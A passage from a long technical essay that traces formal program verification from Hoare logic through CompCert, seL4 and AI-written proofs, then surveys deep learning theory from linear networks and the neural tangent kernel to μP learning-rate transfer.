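so it stays true. The loop stops only when $r<y$. At that point $x=r+yq$ and the remainder is smaller than the divisor, which is what division requires. The general rule is that if $P\wedge B\,\{S\}\,P$, then

$$P\ \{\textbf{while } B \textbf{ do } S\}\ \neg B\wedge P$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". Hoare's full formal proof takes twelve lines.

The proof does not show that the loop stops, and if $y$ is 0 it never does. Filliâtre's modern version in *Euclidean division* therefore requires $y$ to be positive. It also states that $r$ falls in every round but never goes below zero, which guarantees that the loop ends.

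The specification has a gap too. It doesn't require the program to leave $x$ and $y$, the numbers being divided, unchanged, though anyone using the program would assume that it does. A program that set $x$, $q$ and $r$ to 0 and $y$ to 1, whatever the inputs, would also satisfy the specification, because $0=0+1\times0$ and $0<1$.

Hoare wanted to prove nontrivial programs correct, along with the compilers that translate them and the hardware that runs them, so that users could trust the results as far as they trusted the electronics. He listed what his rules did not yet cover, including arrays, files, subroutines and programs that run in parallel. He expected real difficulty with pointers, which let one part of a program change memory that another part is using. He thought proofs of nontrivial programs would stay rare until much more powerful techniques existed.

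### The 1979 critique

Ten years later, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that the plan was bound to fail. They called its generalization step "the scaling-up argument". According to this argument, researchers had verified small algorithms, such as one that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and would gradually verify harder ones. The small proofs would add up to a proof of a large system, since large systems are made of such algorithms.

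De Millo and colleagues accepted that researchers would verify harder algorithms, but argued that this would not scale up to verifying large systems, because large systems are not made of such algorithms. They cited an estimate that more than half the code in a production system consists of user interfaces and error messages, and much of the rest is patches.

They had four further objections. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, rework it and use it, but nobody would read a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program. Real programs also change constantly, and they saw no reason to think a proof would survive a change to even one line. The specification of a real system can be nearly as long as the system itself. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, had more than 3,000 pay rates. Finally, someone has to turn informal requirements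 into a formal specification, and no proof can show that the two match.

They noted that nobody had yet verified a working system, and spoke of the "basic impossibility" of verifying one large and flexible enough for a real-world task. They predicted that even if someone built an automatic verifier, it would never report that such a program was correct, because large programs always contain mistakes.

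Leslie Lamport, a specialist in programs that run in parallel, replied the same year in a *Letter to the Editor*. He thought the paper made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions. In his view, it offered a choice between sensible engineering without verification and an unrealistic kind of verification that only naive supporters defended, though he admitted that there were quite a few of them. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) returned to the argument, as did *Revisiting an early critique of formal verification*, a March 2025 post by Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle. Lipton (2019) reported that when an editor planned to reprint the paper in a collection of classics, a colleague objected to its "polemical overreach", a phrase Lipton used as the title of his post.

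### Systems built to be verified

An operating system's kernel is the part that runs with full control of the hardware, so any mistake in it can damage everything else. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reviews the early attempts to verify one. In the late 1970s, a team at UCLA completed 90% of a specification and 20% of the proofs about the code in five person-years. The simplifications that made the proofs possible also made the kernel about ten times slower.

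In 1989 Computational Logic Inc., a Texas company, published proofs for a stack with a microprocessor design at the bottom, an assembly language above it, and a compiler for a small programming language at the top. The researchers proved that each layer correctly implemented the one above it, so a proof about a program at the top also applied to the chip's behaviour. This achieved Hoare's goal on a small scale. The company's William Bevier also verified KIT, a small kernel of 320 lines of assembly code. Klein and colleagues describe KIT as highly idealised, and the stack's languages were invented for the project.

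A later German project, Verisoft, went further with a similar stack, but its kernel ran about a hundred times slower than a normal one. By then researchers had shown that they could combine proofs about different layers, but not that they could verify a system people would choose to use.

### CompCert

A compiler translates source code into processor instructions. A bug in the compiler can turn a correct program into an incorrect one without anyone noticing. The first published proof of a compiler, in 1967, covered only arithmetic expressions. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes how CompCert extended this work to a large part of C, the language of most kernels and much aircraft software.

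If $S$ is the source program, $C$ the compiled code and $B$ a behaviour, meaning the inputs and outputs of a run and whether it ends, the main theorem is

$$\mathrm{Comp}(S)=\mathrm{OK}(C)\ \text{ and }\ S\Downarrow B\quad\Longrightarrow\quad C\Downarrow B$$

for every $B$ in which the program doesn't perform an undefined operation, such as reading past the end of an array. $S\Downarrow B$ means that running $S$ produces $B$. So whenever the compiler succeeds, the compiled code does what the source program would have done. Leroy points out that a compiler that always reported an error would satisfy the theorem too. Users have to find out by testing whether CompCert can compile the programs they care about.

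CompCert translates programs in 14 steps through eight intermediate languages. Leroy proved each step correct separately by matching every move of the step's input program to moves of its output program that have the same visible effects. Doing two behaviour-preserving steps in a row also preserves behaviour, so the 14 small proofs together prove the whole translation correct.

Leroy also avoided proving some of the hardest parts of the compiler correct. A processor has only a few registers, the fast storage that instructions work on, and the compiler must decide which of a program's many temporary values go into which register. Two values can share a register only if the program never needs both at once. Finding a good assignment is hard, and so is verifying a program that searches for one, but checking a finished assignment is easy. Leroy therefore left the search unverified and proved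 the checker correct, and compilation stops if the check fails.

The development took about three person-years and ran to 42,000 lines for the proof assistant Coq. Of these, 14% were the compiler, 10% were definitions of the languages, and 76% were proof. By 2011 it had grown to 50,000 lines and four person-years (Leroy 2011, *Verifying a compiler*). On a small set of test programs, code from the verified compiler ran 12% slower than code from the standard compiler GCC at its second optimization level.

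The 2009 proof didn't cover the parser that reads the source text, or the assembler and linker that produce the final file. It also assumed that the definitions of C and of the processor's instructions were right, and that Coq and the tools that turned Leroy's Coq code into a working program worked correctly.

### seL4

In the same year a team in Sydney finished verifying seL4, a kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The team's first report, *seL4*, describes a proof in three layers. The top layer specifies what the kernel does. The middle layer, which comes from a prototype written in Haskell, specifies how the kernel does it, and the bottom layer is the C code. For example, when the kernel chooses which task to run next, the top layer allows any task that is ready, the middle layer fixes a rule based on priorities, and the C code carries out that rule with lists and pointers.

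The team proved in Isabelle that each layer refines the one above, meaning that the upper layer allows everything the lower layer can do. The C code therefore never does anything the top specification forbids. The kernel can't crash, read past the end of an array or get stuck in an endless loop, whatever the programs running on it do.

In 2009 the team assumed that the C compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. Later work removed the compiler from this list by proving that the compiled binary matched the C. The team also proved that the kernel, if set up properly, stops programs from changing or learning data that they have no right to. Both results came much more cheaply than the original proof:

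| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General tools and libraries for the proofs | 9 |
| Specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the middle layer refines the top layer | 8 |
| Proof that the C code refines the middle layer | 3 |
| Security proofs | 4.1 |
| Proof about the compiled binary | 2 |

Proving the kernel correct took roughly nine times as much work as writing it. Klein and colleagues estimated that proving another such kernel correct with the same methods would take only six person-years, because the tools now existed. The proof was about 200,000 lines long in 2009, and by 2014 the proofs and specifications together came to 480,000 lines.

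Before the main work of verifying the C code began, students' projects and an adaptation to another processor had turned up 16 bugs in it. The proof exposed another 144. Most were typing errors and similar slips, but many could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

### Changing the system to suit the proof

The seL4 team wrote a new kernel rather than proving an existing operating system correct, and made many decisions with the proof in mind.

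One choice was to build a microkernel, which contains only the functions that need full control of the hardware. File systems, network software and nearly all device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs, and the proof does not cover them. Those programs also decide how to share out memory, so the team had to prove only that the kernel's mechanism for sharing it is safe, not that the programs use it well.

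The verified version also runs on a single processor. It switches off interrupts, the device signals that make a processor pause its current work, except at a few chosen points, so the team never had to reason about two pieces of kernel code running at once. The programmers avoided some common C features, such as `goto` and function calls through pointers. Writing the prototype in Haskell made it obvious where one part of the kernel changed data that another part used.

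These choices did not slow the kernel much. Sending a message between programs took 227 processor cycles in the verified version and 188 in the team's fastest unverified one. The verified version performed much better than UCLA's kernel and Verisoft.

Verisoft's successor project set out to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V, a commercial system that lets several operating systems share one computer and that had not been designed for proof. According to Klein and colleagues, the researchers gave up and demonstrated some of their techniques on a small "baby-hypervisor" instead.

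Researchers therefore reached the realistic case partly by shrinking the system until the method could handle it. This is reasonable engineering, since a small kernel can protect a much larger system from failures in its other parts. But it gives little reason to expect the method to work on a system that nobody can redesign or make smaller.

### The critics' predictions

Researchers did eventually verify a useful system, contrary to the claim that no one could. In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, security experts first took control of a small quadcopter drone in flight. Other researchers then rewrote most of its software in languages that rule out common memory errors. They proved, among other things, that the drone would ignore any message from a sender without the right credentials. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that the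 security experts then had six weeks with the full source code and couldn't break in. The test excluded physical access to the drone, and the researchers did not claim to prevent radio jamming.

De Millo and colleagues were right that hardly anyone would read such proofs, but wrong to conclude that this made them worthless, because proof assistants check every step with a small core program. The seL4 team estimated that an independent checker could be written in a few hundred lines. People still have to read the specification and the assumptions, so the social process that the critics valued now applies mainly to these.

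CompCert's small proofs combined into a proof of the whole compiler because a compiler naturally divides into steps. Small proofs did not combine this way for seL4 because the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another. The seL4 team had to prove that every operation preserved about 80 invariants, including operations that seemed unrelated to them. This work took 80% of the effort on the upper proof.

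The prediction about changes was half right. Proofs do survive changes, and the team kept seL4's proof up to date for years. But Klein and colleagues found that the size of a change is a poor guide to the cost of proving the kernel correct again:

| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small optimization | About 1 day to write | 2–3 days |
| New call that combines existing ones | 1 day to design and write | About a week |
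| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Altered 12% of the Haskell code and added 37% | 1.5–2 person-years, or 32% of the earlier proof effort |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year, or 17% of the original effort |

The reply permissions took a lot of work because they broke assumptions the rest of the proof relied on. This is close to what De Millo and colleagues meant when they called programs discontinuous.

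Automation also improved more than the critics had expected. Many questions about programs reduce to logic problems like 3-SAT. Fisher and colleagues cite an experiment that ran old and new solvers on the same 2011 machine. The best solver of 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds for 80 problems, and the best solver of 2011 needed about 40 seconds.

### Errors outside the proof

The critics' point about specifications has held up best, and CompCert offers good evidence for it. Researchers at the University of Utah wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM.

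Testing also found bugs in CompCert. One test program checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. The comparison is always true, but CompCert's compiled code gave false because it treated the comparison as unsigned. This bug and five similar ones were in the unverified front end. Leroy later extended the proof to cover more of that code.

Another problem came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit field can't hold a number below −32,768. The description left out this limit, so the proof was valid only for the processor as described. The assembler rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted.

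The testers found no errors in the verified middle part of CompCert, but found some in the same part of every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, six years of processor time had revealed no wrong translations by the version then in development. Later tests found cases in which CompCert stopped with an internal error, according to a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*. These failures don't contradict the theorem, which applies only when compilation succeeds.

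### Proofs written by AI

Much of the effort on seL4 came from people who could write proofs, and AI systems can now do a good deal of that work. AutoReal-Prover, a fairly small language model trained to write such proofs, proved 341 of 660 theorems from the seL4 project (51.67%). A system presented at OSDI 2026, an operating systems conference, scored 77.6% on another seL4 benchmark by using a language model to suggest proof steps and searching through the possible continuations. In the lf-lean project, AI translated 1,276 statements from a logic textbook written for Coq into Lean, 97% of them without human help.

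AI agents have since written the Lean-verified proof about Navier–Stokes, so these figures probably understate what the best current models can do. But all three tests are easier than verifying new software, for reasons unrelated to the model's skill.

Every theorem in the seL4 tests was known to be true. When a proof of new software fails, the fault may be in the code, the specification or an invariant, and someone has to work out which. During the upper proof, the seL4 team made about 300 changes to the top specification and 200 to the middle one, and about half of them corrected bugs. The benchmarks also start from invariants and supporting theorems that the team had spent years finding. The seL4 proofs are public, so some of them may have been in a model's training data. In lf-lean, the original statement serves as the specification, because the translation only has to be equivalent to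 it.

A system with a high success rate on individual theorems can also fail to finish most groups of them. If it proves each theorem with probability 0.776, independently of the others, it will prove all ten theorems in a group only about 8% of the time, since $0.776^{10}\approx0.08$.

A more demanding case is a version of zlib, a widely used library for compressing data, that AI agents wrote in Lean in early 2026 and proved correct. The central theorem is that decompressing compressed data always gives back the original:

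$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(x))=x$$

By itself this equation doesn't require any compression. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it.

A tester who fed the library random inputs then found an overflow in Lean's runtime, the unverified code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. If a program requested an array whose size was close to the 64-bit maximum, the runtime added space for a header, and the total wrapped round to a small number. The runtime then reserved too little memory for the array, and the program could write past the end of the reserved block. The theorem about zlib was still true, because it concerns mathematical sequences of bytes, which take up no memory. In 1969, Hoare had listed this kind of wrapping as one of three ways a computer might handle numbers that are too large.

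### The score at four dates

Someone scoring Hoare's programme would have reached different verdicts at different times.

| Date | What researchers had verified | Score at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Small algorithms, but no working system | Stalled |
| 1996 | A chip design, a compiler and a small kernel, all made for the purpose | Stalled |
| 2009 | A compiler for most of C and a general-purpose microkernel | Carried over |
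| 2026 | The same systems, extended and kept up to date, and cryptographic code in web browsers | Carried over |

Hoare would have agreed with the 1996 verdict. That year he published *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, in which he conceded that the problems his research was meant to solve had done less harm than he expected. A scorer might instead have chosen "changed the question", since many researchers had turned to checking hardware designs and finding bugs automatically. By 2009, either verdict would have looked premature.

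seL4 counts as "carried over" because its proof fairly clearly depended on the base case. It uses Hoare's logic, and most of the work went into invariants, which do the same job for a kernel as $x=r+yq$ does for the division loop. CompCert is less clear. Leroy wrote the compiler inside Coq's own language partly so that he wouldn't need Hoare logic to reason about it, and its ancestor is the 1967 proof about arithmetic expressions. That was also a toy case whose method grew, so the score is the same.

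The score applies only to small, critical systems that engineers design for verification. Hoare also hoped that proof would replace much of the testing of ordinary software, which has not happened. That wider goal would have scored as "stalled" at each of the first three dates. AI may be changing how much work verification takes quickly enough that a score in 2026 would be premature.

### Neural networks

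Researchers have begun a similar research programme for neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford introduced Reluplex, a method for verifying neural networks, and applied it to 45 networks from a prototype system that helps drones avoid collisions. Each network had 300 neurons. Among other properties, they checked that the network does not report that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

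These networks contain no loops, so they don't need invariants, but the number of cases makes them hard to verify. Each neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If we knew which neurons had positive inputs, the network would be a linear function, and a standard method could check the property quickly. But 300 neurons allow $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2\times10^{90}$. Reluplex delays splitting each neuron into its two cases for as long as possible, and often rules out a huge number of combinations at once. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is as hard as Clique, so no method is likely to be fast on every network.

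Newer tools calculate upper and lower bounds for each neuron, layer by layer, and split into cases only when the bounds are too loose. Bounds can be loose because they treat neurons separately. Suppose two neurons both output $x$, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next neuron subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0, but separate bounds allow anything from −1 to 1. This looseness accumulates in a deep network.

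Since 2022, the annual competition for these tools has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The tools have settled some of the questions about it, but most of the competition's networks are far smaller. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16.

The questions have also become less ambitious as the networks have grown. For an image classifier the usual property is robustness,

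$$|x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every pixel } i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{label}(x')=\mathrm{label}(x)$$

which means that no small change to a particular image $x$ changes its label. If the network calls a cat a dog, a proof of robustness shows that it will go on doing so when the picture changes slightly. Researchers check this property because nobody can write a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a cat.

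The collision-avoidance networks had a specification because aircraft have positions and speeds, and engineers could state in those terms what the system must not do. Developers want a general language model to be honest and to avoid causing harm, but nobody has turned either requirement into a formula over words or weights, so the realistic case has not yet been stated in a form that could be proved. De Millo and colleagues' remark about informal wishes applies much more strongly to a language model than to a payroll, because a payroll's 3,000 rates are at least written down. Verification of networks is still too new to score.

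## Deep learning theory: from solvable networks to real ones

Verification researchers start with a finished network and work out what it can output. Deep learning theorists want to know how training produces that network, including what it learns first and how much data it needs. Their realistic case is the networks that engineers train in practice, mostly by trial and error. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) admit in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that theory plays little role in this daily work. Theorists have started with networks simple enough to solve exactly and worked toward the realistic case from there.

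Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The values inside the network are called its features. Gradient descent trains the network by starting from random weights and repeatedly changing each one slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of the network's error on its training examples. The learning rate sets the size of the changes.

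### Deep linear networks

Without the nonlinear functions, a network is just a product of matrices:

$$f(x)=W_LW_{L-1}\cdots W_1x$$

A deep linear network can compute only what a single matrix can, but its training is nonlinear because the weights multiply one another. In 2014 Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli found exact solutions for how such networks learn, hoping to narrow the gap between theory and practice.

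They divided the task into separate directions. Each direction pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the desired outputs, and has a singular value $s$ that measures how strongly the two go together. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the initial weights line up with these directions, each direction trains independently of the others. In a two-layer network, let $a$ and $b$ be the weights that the two layers give to one direction. What the network has learned so far is $u=ab$, which should reach $s$. With very small steps, gradient descent gives

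$$\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab)$$

It follows that $a^2-b^2$ never changes. If the two weights start equal they stay equal, and then

$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u\,(s-u),\qquad u(t)=\frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right)e^{-2st}}$$

where $u_0$ is the starting value. Learning is slow at first, speeds up, and levels off at $s$. If $u_0=0.001$, a direction with $s=4$ is half learned at time 1.04, and one with $s=1$ at time 3.45. In a network with one layer the equation would be $du/dt=s-u$, and every direction would be half learned at time 0.69, whatever its singular value. Learning the strongest directions first is therefore an effect of depth.

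Suppose a network has to learn the properties of many living things. The difference between plants and animals affects more properties than the difference between roses and daisies, so it has a larger singular value and the network learns it sooner.

Real networks behave somewhat like this. Simon and colleagues cite several experiments in which nonlinear networks learned simple functions before complicated ones. The constant $a^2-b^2$ also has counterparts in nonlinear networks, which theorists traced to symmetries. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron (one that outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise) and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the network's output.

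The exact solution has not extended in the same way. A linear network can't learn to output 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and in a nonlinear network the directions generally don't stay separate. Theorists have solved some special nonlinear cases, such as two-layer networks whose neurons square their inputs. Simon and colleagues write that each case captures a slice of the problem, "yet no unified framework has emerged".

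The work on linear networks therefore scores as "stalled" as of April 2026, twelve years after the solution by Saxe and colleagues. The score could easily change, because theorists are still adding special cases and program verification looked stalled for longer before it succeeded.

### Infinitely wide networks before training

Other theorists kept the nonlinear functions and let the number of neurons in each layer grow without limit. Physicists do something similar when they derive the gas laws for infinitely many molecules and apply them to the air in a tyre. For one hidden layer of $n$ neurons, the network is

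$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$$

where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Before training, the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero. The output is then a sum of many independent terms, so by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a bell curve as $n$ grows. Radford Neal worked this out in the 1990s. The outputs for several inputs together also follow a multidimensional bell curve. If the $a_j$ have variance 1, their covariance is

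$$\mathbb E\big[f(x)f(x')\big]=\mathbb E_w\big[\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\sigma(w\cdot x')\big]$$

A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. For example, if the neurons are ReLUs with Gaussian weights, the outputs for two inputs at right angles to each other have a correlation of $1/\pi$, or about 0.32.

The factor $1/\sqrt n$ is the only power of $n$ that keeps the output's size stable as $n$ grows. With $1/n$ the output would shrink to zero, and with no factor it would grow without limit. Engineers have used a rule based on the same reasoning to choose initial weights since 1998. But the reasoning applies only to untrained networks, which are also the base case for ARC's estimates of network behaviour.

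### The neural tangent kernel

In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler extended the infinite-width calculation to training. Let $\theta$ be the list of all the weights and $r_i$ the network's error on training example $x_i$. Gradient descent on the squared error, with very small steps, changes the weights at the rate $-\sum_i r_i\nabla_\theta f(x_i)$. The output for any input $x$ therefore changes at the rate

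$$\frac{d f(x)}{dt}=-\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,r_i,\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

$K$ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It measures how much training on $x'$ affects the output for $x$. The equation holds for every network, but usually $K$ changes along with the weights, so nobody can solve it. Jacot and colleagues showed that $K$ stays fixed when the width is infinite. The errors on the training examples then follow

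$$r(t)=e^{-Kt}\,r(0)$$

where $K$ is now the table of kernel values between training examples. The errors all go to zero as long as this table has no zero eigenvalue.

We can see why $K$ stays fixed by counting powers of $n$ in the one-layer formula above. Each neuron's contribution to the output includes the factor $1/\sqrt n$, so the gradient for its weights does too, and training moves those weights by about $1/\sqrt n$. This changes the neuron's contribution by about $1/\sqrt n\times1/\sqrt n=1/n$. There are $n$ neurons, so the output changes by an amount that doesn't depend on $n$. With a million neurons, the network still learns even though each neuron's weights move by only about a thousandth.

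The curvature of $\sigma$ adds a correction of about $1/\sqrt n\times(1/\sqrt n)^2$ per neuron. Over all the neurons this comes to $1/\sqrt n$, which vanishes as the network gets wider. We can therefore replace the network with its linear approximation around the initial weights $\theta_0$:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

In this limit, hidden features don't change noticeably during training, so the network learns only how to combine the random features it started with. In 2019 Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues named this lazy training. Useful networks change their features during training, which theorists call feature learning. An image classifier, for example, starts with random filters and develops detectors for edges and textures.

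### Tests of the kernel theory

The theory does describe the beginning of training. *Position* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) recounts a 2019 experiment in which image classifiers at first closely followed their linear approximations. The match was better for wider networks and weakened as the features changed.

Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested whether the theory is useful in three areas where other researchers had relied on it.

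One was faster training. An earlier theorem guarantees that natural gradient descent, a more elaborate training method, converges quickly if the initial kernel has no zero eigenvalue and the gradients of the output stay nearly constant near the initial weights. Both conditions hold at infinite width. Wenger and colleagues found that finite networks needed at most a few hundred neurons to meet the kernel condition. But the gradients never stayed constant enough, even in a two-layer network with ten million neurons and only 16 data points.

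They also tested a program that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. It needs to estimate how uncertain its predictions are so that it can try options it has little data on. When they used NTK theory to set how much the program explored, it explored far too much and often did no better than choosing at random. The researchers who had proposed this way of setting exploration had used a simple constant in their own experiments.

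The last test was whether wider networks forget less. A network that learns a series of tasks tends to get worse at the early ones, and the theory suggests that width should reduce this because the weights of wider networks hardly change. Wider two-layer networks did forget less on rotated images of digits. In deeper image classifiers, width reduced forgetting only if the researchers stopped training early, before the networks had learned each task well.

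These tests don't rule out that still wider networks would behave as predicted, and a 2026 proof shows how wide would certainly be enough. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, used Lean to verify that a two-layer network's training error shrinks exponentially,

$$\|r(t)\|^2\le\|y\|^2e^{-\lambda_0t/2}$$

where $y$ is the list of correct outputs and $\lambda_0$ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel. To guarantee this with 99% probability, the theorem requires between $2.5\times10^{15}$ and $5.4\times10^{15}$ neurons for typical sets of 16 data points, and between $1.0\times10^{16}$ and $5.5\times10^{16}$ for 32. Even the smallest of these numbers is about 14,000 times GPT-3's total number of weights.

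Zhu's widths are sufficient for convergence but not necessary, so much smaller networks may well converge too. Almost all of the required width comes from the step that keeps the kernel nearly constant. The step that makes the initial kernel close to its infinite-width value needs only a few hundred million neurons. The ten-million-neuron test by Wenger and colleagues is better evidence about how real networks behave, because they measured the gradients directly.

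### Where the kernel still works

The best evidence for the kernel comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train an already trained language model a little more for a particular purpose. Simon and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that a model's behaviour during fine-tuning is close to linear in its weights. This makes sense, because the model has already learned useful features and may need only to recombine them. But near-linear behaviour during fine-tuning doesn't explain how the model learned those features.

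Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, defends infinite-width kernels more directly. Sernau argues that an infinitely wide network already contains every feature that training could have produced, so the last layer can select the useful ones. Sernau therefore partly attributes the kernels' weak performance to the training method. The usual kernels correspond to training with plain gradient descent, while engineers mostly use Adam, which adapts the size of each weight's steps.

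To test this, Sernau trained six-layer language models with different versions of one component. The standard kernel did worse than an ordinary component of the same width with frozen features, so a lack of feature learning can't fully explain the gap. A kernel based on Adam matched the frozen component. But Sernau did not show, by experiment or theory, that a kernel of practical width can match a component that learns its features, and left that comparison to future work. The argument about infinite width also doesn't account for the computation required, since a finite network has only the features it happened to start with.

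St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, question the claim that features stay fixed. If each of $n$ neurons changes by $1/\sqrt n$, the squared changes add up to $n\times1/n=1$, so the layer as a whole moves. They confirmed this experimentally and proved that the last hidden layer doesn't stay constant. This is a fair correction to the usual description, but the length of the feature vector grows like $\sqrt n$, so the change relative to that length still shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

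Most theorists have concluded that NTK theory is missing something. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, credit it with reviving research on kernel regression, an older statistical method that fits data using a fixed kernel. That research now gives precise formulas for how the error falls as the amount of data grows. But Li and colleagues write that NTK theory can't address feature learning, which most researchers believe makes neural networks better than older methods.

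Work on the neural tangent kernel (NTK) is classified as "changed the question" as of 2026, because its most complete results are now about kernel regression. It is also marked "reversed answer" because features stay fixed during training in the simplified case but change in real networks.

### A limit in which features change

The lazy regime comes from the factor $1/\sqrt n$, not from infinite width itself. Around 2018 several groups studied networks with one hidden layer and a factor of $1/n$ instead. Each neuron's gradient is then about $1/n$, so they raised the learning rate in proportion to $n$.

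| | NTK scaling | Mean-field scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Factor in front of the sum | $1/\sqrt n$ | $1/n$ |
| Learning rate | Fixed | Proportional to $n$ |
| Change in each neuron | About $1/\sqrt n$ | Does not shrink with $n$ |
| Change in the output | Does not shrink with $n$ | Does not shrink with $n$ |

With this scaling, every neuron moves by a noticeable amount, however many there are. Theorists call it the mean-field limit because they describe the distribution of neurons rather than individual neurons. The equations are harder than in the lazy regime because the kernel changes during training.

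Chizat and colleagues showed the difference in a finite network by training 200 neurons to imitate a network with three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the neurons grew and gathered around the directions of the target network's three neurons. With a multiplier of 30, the neurons hardly moved, although the loss still fell. Simon and colleagues reproduced this result.

Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended the second limit to networks of any depth in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020). They considered every way of scaling the initial weights and learning rates by powers of the width, and proved that any stable scaling that lets the network learn gives either a fixed kernel or feature learning, but not both. This is the limited barrier mentioned earlier, which rules out feature learning in the lazy limit but also showed theorists which other scalings to try. Yang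 and Hu named the scaling with the most feature learning the maximal update parametrization, or μP. On two small tasks, learning word meanings and recognizing handwritten characters from a few examples, the infinite μP network outperformed both the kernels and finite networks.

### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Engineers must choose a learning rate before training, and a bad choice can ruin the result. They can try dozens of values on a small model but not on one that costs millions of dollars to train. Under standard scaling, the best value for a small model is wrong for a large one. In one of Yang and Hu's later experiments, the best value changed roughly tenfold as the width grew from 256 to 8,192.

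Tensor Programs V uses a simpler problem to explain why the best learning rate changes with a network's width. Suppose we add $n$ random numbers with mean zero and variance one, and multiply the sum by a constant $c$ to give it a typical size of 2. The best $c$ is 0.2 for $n=100$ and 0.02 for $n=10{,}000$, so copying 0.2 from the small problem would make the result ten times too large. If we instead write $c=\alpha/\sqrt n$, the best $\alpha$ is 2 in both cases and can be copied. Similarly, each learning rate in μP is a constant multiplied by a power of the width, so the constant can be copied. For the hidden layers of a network trained with Adam, the learning rate should be proportional to 1/width.

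Yang, Hu and their colleagues tested this on language models in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). They tuned a model with 13 million weights and used its settings to train BERT-large, which has 350 million. The resulting model beat the published scores, and the tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. They also tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion, about 170 times as many. The larger model again beat the published results, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as training it.

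The theory covered only width. The experiments suggested that settings also transfer across depth, batch size and length of training, at least for transformers, the networks behind language models. Settings meant to prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, did not transfer.

Developers quickly adopted μP. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several openly documented language models trained with versions of it, and reports hints of similar methods in Llama 4, Grok-2 and GPT-4.

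### Why the transfer works, and where it fails

Kosson and colleagues also found that μP's success has less to do with its theory than most people thought. When a training step changes a layer's weights $W$ by $\Delta W$, the layer's outputs $Y$ change by a proportion

$$\frac{\|\Delta Y\|}{\|Y\|}=\rho\,\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|}$$

where $\rho$ measures how much better the change lines up with the layer's inputs than the existing weights do. The derivation of μP assumes that $\rho$ grows like the square root of the width. If a layer becomes 16 times wider, its weights should therefore change by a quarter as much, proportionally, at each step.

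In the language models that Kosson and colleagues trained, this was true only briefly at the start. After that, $\rho$ fell to about 1 at every width, so wide and narrow layers needed the same proportional change. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, provided it. Under weight decay, the proportional change eventually settles at a level that depends on $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. If a layer becomes $m$ times wider, μP divides $\eta$ by $m$. Learning rates transferred well only when $\lambda$ was also multiplied by $m$, which keeps $\eta\lambda$ the same. In practice, μP mostly gives wide networks a gentler start, and Kosson and colleagues got most of the same benefit from a longer warmup, a period at the beginning when the learning rate rises gradually.

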